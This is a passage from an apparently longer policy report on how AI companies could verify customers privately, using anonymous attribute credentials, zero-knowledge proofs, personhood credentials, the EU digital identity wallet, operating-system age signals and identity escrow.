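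The bank figures show that flexibility and outside services reduce the disadvantage of small firms without removing it. They do not show that the checks drove small banks out of business, since many could bear a burden of 2 percent of expenses. An AI law with a threshold based on a model's abilities could be less burdensome than the banking rules, but the developers it covered would still face a sudden cost when they released their first dangerous model. A small company might respond by selling the model to a larger one, or by publishing the weights so that it had no customers to check.

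## Can customers be checked without a central store of their documents?

An AI company can learn that a customer is an adult without seeing her passport, if someone who has checked the passport confirms that one fact in a form the company can verify. This kind of digital confirmation is called an attribute credential. The Cryptography Engineering blog primer *Anonymous credentials* (2026) traces the idea to David Chaum, a cryptographer who worried in the 1980s about what computers would do to privacy, and describes the aim as "authentication without identification".

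### One check, many answers

Suppose Canada's passport office issued attribute credentials and the Canadian founder of the hospital-security firm wanted one.

1. The office checks her papers once. It signs a digital record of her name, birth date, nationality and passport number, and sends it to her phone. Only the office can produce this signature, but anyone can check it against a key that the office publishes.
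2. Her phone stores the record with a secret key of its own, so a thief who copied the record alone could not use it.
3. When she signs up for an AI model, the company asks whether she is over 18.
4. Her phone sends the answer, with evidence that it comes from a record the office signed. The company checks the evidence itself and never contacts the office, which therefore does not learn that she uses the model.

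Digital driving licences already allow some checks without a central store of documents. According to *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025), the international standard for these licences lets a phone confirm that its owner is over a certain age without giving a birth date. But the standard also allows an online mode in which the service asks the issuing authority directly, and the authority could then see where the owner used the licence.

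Even if the phone hides her other details, an AI company, a pharmacy and a newspaper that receive the same signature can compare records and see that one person visited all three. Slides by HPI, a German computing institute, call an ordinary signature a "unique identifier" for this reason. The passport office could send her a batch of single-use copies with different signatures, which the services could not match. But the office made every signature, so it could still identify her if a service sent it a signature.

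### Proving something without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend wants to convince him that they differ without saying which is which. He shows her the balls, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If she could see no difference, she would guess correctly half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers in a row are strong evidence that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

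Credentials do the same with numbers. The phone holds a secret number x and publishes y = gˣ, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number p. To show that it knows x, the phone picks a random number r and sends t = gʳ. The company replies with a random number c. The phone sends s = r + cx, and the company checks that, after the same division,

gˢ = t × yᶜ

With g = 2, p = 23 and x = 6, the published y is 18. If r = 3 and c = 4, then t = 8 and s = 27, and both sides of the equation equal 9. The phone never sends x or r. Real systems use numbers so large that no known method can recover x from y, and someone who doesn't know x could pass the check only by guessing c in advance.

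The same technique works for facts in a signed record. *EL PASSO* (2020), a paper on website logins, gives the example of an issuer that certifies a user's age as 20. The user can then prove that the certified age is over 18 without revealing the exact age.

These proofs used to be slow with the type of signature that digital identity documents commonly use. *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024) describes a method that completes a full document check on a phone in 1.2 seconds. Google Wallet now uses this method for age checks, according to Mohnblatt's *Highlights of libZK, the Google Wallet ZKP*. Part 2 of Cryptography Engineering's *Anonymous credentials* reports that Apple and the web security company Cloudflare already use a simpler kind of anonymous credential called Privacy Pass.

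### Proving that she is not on an excluded list

Feldman and colleagues would bar people convicted under biological weapons laws from hosted biology tools. Suppose a government keeps a list of those people's passport numbers, which in order are 1204, 3377, 5861 and 9012, and the founder's number is 4410.

The government signs each pair of neighbouring numbers on the list. Her phone takes the pair 3377 and 5861 and proves that the passport office signed her record, that the government signed the pair, and that her number falls between the two. The company learns only that these three things are true, and doesn't see her number or the pair. The owner of passport 5861 cannot produce such a proof, because no signed pair has 5861 strictly between its numbers. The government would also have to date the pairs, or someone added to the list yesterday could use an old pair.

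Anonymous checks work for lists of document numbers but work badly for sanctions lists, which companies usually search by name and birth date. An innocent person with a common name could fail an anonymous check, as she could an ordinary one, and would then have to reveal her identity to resolve the match.

### One credential per person

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. They were mainly worried about AI-run accounts that pose as people online. An issuer, such as a government or a private body, gives each person at most one credential, and the holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service.

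In one version, the issuer keeps a list of public keys, and each person who enrols adds one. The matching secret key stays on the person's phone. The phone proves that it holds the secret key for an entry on the list without revealing which one. It also calculates a number from the secret key and the service's name. This number is always the same at that service and different at every other. The service can use it to count a person's accounts or refuse someone it has banned. The issuer records which passports have been used, so that nobody can enrol twice with the same one, but does not need to record which key each person added.

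Limiting each credential to one account would make networks of fake accounts much harder to assemble. The Alibaba campaign used almost 25,000 accounts. If Anthropic had enforced this limit and accepted only one issuer, the campaign would have needed almost 25,000 people. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that nobody depends on just one, but this weakens the limit because one person could get a credential from each. With three issuers, about 8,300 people could have supplied the accounts, though quick bans would have raised that number.

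OpenAI's limit of one account per person has a similar effect, but the company or its contractor must keep some record of each ID to enforce it. Neither limit would stop a reseller that signs up as a company, because a personhood credential contains no information about businesses.

Adler and colleagues discuss four areas of risk:

- **Access.** People without identity documents could be shut out, and older people may struggle with the technology.
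- **Free expression.** People may speak less freely if they doubt that the pseudonyms protect them, and a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents.
- **Power.** Issuers and large online services could gain control over who takes part in online life.
- **Attacks and mistakes.** An issuer could create false people, a dishonest service could trick users into uploading their IDs, and users could lose their phones.

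Two of the paper's three lead authors had ties to OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, a credential based on iris scans. The paper says it doesn't endorse World ID or any other system, but it notes that some existing schemes come with a cryptocurrency, which complicates the issuer's motives. By July 2024 World ID had about 6 million users, the largest user count the paper reports, and several countries had investigated how it handled people's data.

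### The European wallet in late 2026

The largest attempt to put attribute credentials into general use is the European Union's digital identity wallet, a free phone app that holds official documents. Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026) explains that every member state must offer one by 24 December 2026 and that certain private companies must accept it a year later. Individuals can choose whether to use it, and a user can prove that she is over 18 without giving her birth date. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to accept it from July 2027, according to the Bulgarian news site Mediapool's *България и още две държави в ЕС няма да изпълнят крайния срок*. The wallet will therefore be used for ordinary banking KYC, where the bank does learn the customer's name.

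Most EU countries will miss the deadline for digital identity wallets. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that only three had delivered. In October, El Español's *La cartera de identidad digital europea no llegará por Navidad* (2026) listed Italy, Greece and Denmark as ready to try, six countries as testing, 17 as still working on it and Bulgaria as admitting it would be late. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven* put Italy, France and Finland furthest ahead, so it is unclear which countries are leading. Germany plans to launch on 2 January 2027, possibly with very limited functions, and Sweden in 2028 at the earliest. By December, a Latvian official was saying practically no country would be on time, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

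AI companies could not yet rely on the wallet. A service has to register before it can request a user's data, and El Español found in October that the list of approved services was still empty. Thomas Lohninger, who runs the digital-rights group epicenter.works, estimated in September that the technical standards were 50 to 60 percent complete.

The privacy of the finished wallet is also in doubt. Under EU law, wallet providers must not be able to see what users do, but *EUDI wallet a wallet full of loopholes* reports that epicenter.works found no safeguard against tracking in an early version of the technical framework. Conference slides published by IACR, an association of cryptographers, call it "impossible" to stop an issuer and a service from working together to identify a user under a design built on batches of ordinary signatures, and recommend zero-knowledge proofs. The European Commission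 has revised the framework repeatedly, but digital-rights groups were still warning in September that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026).

### Age signals from the operating system

In August 2026 four US senators, two from each party, introduced the Digital Age Assurance Act, which would create a national system similar to the one in California's AB 1043. According to Biometric Update's *US senators propose operating system-based age assurance framework*, the operating system would convert a user's birth date into one of four age brackets and pass only the bracket to apps, and to websites already legally required to check ages. The bill names verifiable credentials and zero-knowledge proofs as ways to transmit the information, and companies would have to use them "where technically feasible".

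These methods would protect the birth date on its way to the app but would not verify it. The user types it in, and companies that relied on it in good faith would not be liable if the user lied. A formal check would follow only if an app obtained clear and convincing information that the age bracket was wrong. The GUARD Act, as introduced, would not let chatbot companies accept a birth date that the user typed in, so a developer could receive the age signal under one law and still have to check ages under the other.

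The bill has useful limits on data. Companies could not sell the age brackets, combine them with other personal information or use them for advertising, and operating system providers would have to delete or anonymise age data when users closed their accounts. Penalties would reach $7,500 for each intentional violation. Like the GUARD Act, the bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it.

### How well would credentials do the work of KYC?

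| Aim of a customer check | What a credential can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit accounts per person | Give each person one pseudonym at each service | People can lend credentials |
| Keep out a banned customer | Let the service recognise the pseudonym | Other services don't see the ban |
| Confirm age or nationality | Prove the one fact | The issuer must have checked it |
| Screen against an exclusion list | Prove that a number is not on it | Many lists contain only names |
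| Confirm a profession | Prove a certificate or licence | A professional body must issue the credential |
| Identify a company's owners | Little | No issuer may have checked them |
| Name a suspect after a crime | Nothing | The company never had the name |

Feldman and colleagues want biology hosts to share a ban list, but this would not work if each person had a different pseudonym at each host. A group of AI companies could avoid this problem by acting as a single service when calculating pseudonyms, so that each person has the same pseudonym at all of them. Each company could then recognise people the others had banned, but the companies could also combine their records of what each person had asked.

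The credential wouldn't interfere with monitoring, since the developer would still see her requests. She could therefore easily reveal her identity by pasting in a client contract or paying with her own card. Adler and colleagues warn that websites can often recognise people by their browsers, and their credential would not prevent that.

### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

After a serious crime, police need a name, which they cannot get from a pseudonym alone. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they discuss lawsuits over harm done by AI agents. A victim has to identify the person who was using the agent, and could not do so from a personhood credential alone.

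Cryptographers have a partial answer, which is to put the name in escrow. When the founder signed up, her phone would encrypt her name with a key that the AI company did not have and send the company the result. To prevent her from submitting a false name, the phone would also prove in zero knowledge that the encrypted name was the one the passport office had signed. Five independent bodies might each hold part of the key, and any three could together decrypt a name. If a court approved a police request, they would decrypt only that name.

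A thief who broke into the company could not read the sealed names, but this protection would depend on the key-holders staying honest and secure. Someone who obtained three parts of the key could unmask every customer, and a government could pressure the key-holders or change the law so that officials no longer needed a judge's approval. An escrow would also break the central promise of personhood credentials, that nobody can trace a user even if the issuer and the services cooperate. A designer therefore has to choose between keeping that promise and being able to find a criminal.

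The choice matters most for amateur criminals. A name in escrow could have given South Korean police the lead they lacked after the bank hacks, if the attacker used a service that required it. It would have helped much less against a state-backed group such as GTG-1002. Against distillation, the limit on accounts provides most of the protection. Security firms that apply for attack tools would gain little from a pseudonym, because they have to show the developer their contracts and certificates anyway.

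### Lent, lost and unobtainable credentials

Lending out a credential defeats the limit on accounts. Adler and colleagues fear "authentication farms", where people would verify accounts and hand them over to bots. Workers already earn a fraction of a cent for each picture puzzle they solve to get past websites' bot checks. People have more reason to guard their only credential than to refuse another puzzle, but they might still sell access to an AI account they never planned to use. Issuers can ask holders to verify themselves again periodically, which would force the seller to keep cooperating.

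Cancelling a stolen credential is difficult for an issuer that deliberately keeps no record of who holds which one. The issuer can give users backup codes or make credentials expire quickly. A banned customer could also report a credential lost and return under a new pseudonym. To prevent this, the issuer has to make the replacement produce the same pseudonym as the original, which is hard if it doesn't know which credential it is replacing.

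The arrangement also depends on honest issuers. A government that wanted 1,000 accounts for its hackers could enrol 1,000 invented people, and zero-knowledge proofs would confirm that every credential was valid. An AI company could refuse that government's credentials, but the country's honest citizens would lose access unless they could use another issuer. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits of issuers, but an audit arranged by a hostile government would not be credible.

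For people without documents, Adler and colleagues consider fingerprint or iris scans, and vouching by people who already have credentials. Almost everyone has a fingerprint, but a person whose fingerprint is stolen can't replace it. Vouching can show that someone exists, but it is weaker evidence that they haven't already enrolled, because a person with two separate circles of friends might obtain two credentials. A developer that also offered a route that requires no credential, such as a slower check by staff, would exclude fewer people.

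### Simpler safeguards

An AI company that already checks passports can reduce the risks without new cryptography. It can delete the image after the check and keep only a scrambled version of the document number, to recognise a banned customer who returns. The scrambling has to use a secret key stored elsewhere, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and an ordinary computer could find the original by running them all through a known formula in minutes.

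The company can also keep names and conversations in separate systems under different customer numbers, with a third file that links the two and opens only when two employees approve. A thief would have to get into all three to match names to conversations. Legal 500 notes that EU wallet providers must similarly keep wallet data logically separate from their other data. Separation offers little protection against a court, which can order the company to join the records.

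Deleting records after a short period keeps them from both thieves and courts, but it also makes investigations harder. Under a 30-day limit, requests that the South Korean bank hacker sent in late September would have been deleted by the end of October, while the attacker was still unidentified. A company could reduce this problem by keeping records longer only for accounts that its monitoring had flagged.

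The company could ask the customer to send her ID again when she appeals, then delete the copy after deciding the appeal, so that it doesn't build up a store of documents like the one stolen from Discord. The Digital Age Assurance Act would give apps 30 days to decide on a correction to a user's age, which would be a reasonable limit for an AI company too.

All these safeguards depend on the company doing what it promises, and customers can't see whether it does. Cryptography Engineering points out that some age-check laws allow websites to discard identity data but don't require them to, and that advertising gives websites a strong financial reason to keep it. An outside auditor could search for documents that the company should have deleted, and test whether a single employee could link a name to a conversation.

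Credentials reduce the need to trust a company with customers' documents, because the company never receives them. But someone still has to check the software. Neuhaus (2026), in *Anonymous age verification*, describes an earlier EU project on attribute credentials that failed partly because its code ran to hundreds of thousands of lines, which made it hard to audit. Until auditors have examined the newer systems, a company that checks a few hundred security professionals would probably do better to delete their documents promptly and have an auditor confirm the deletion.
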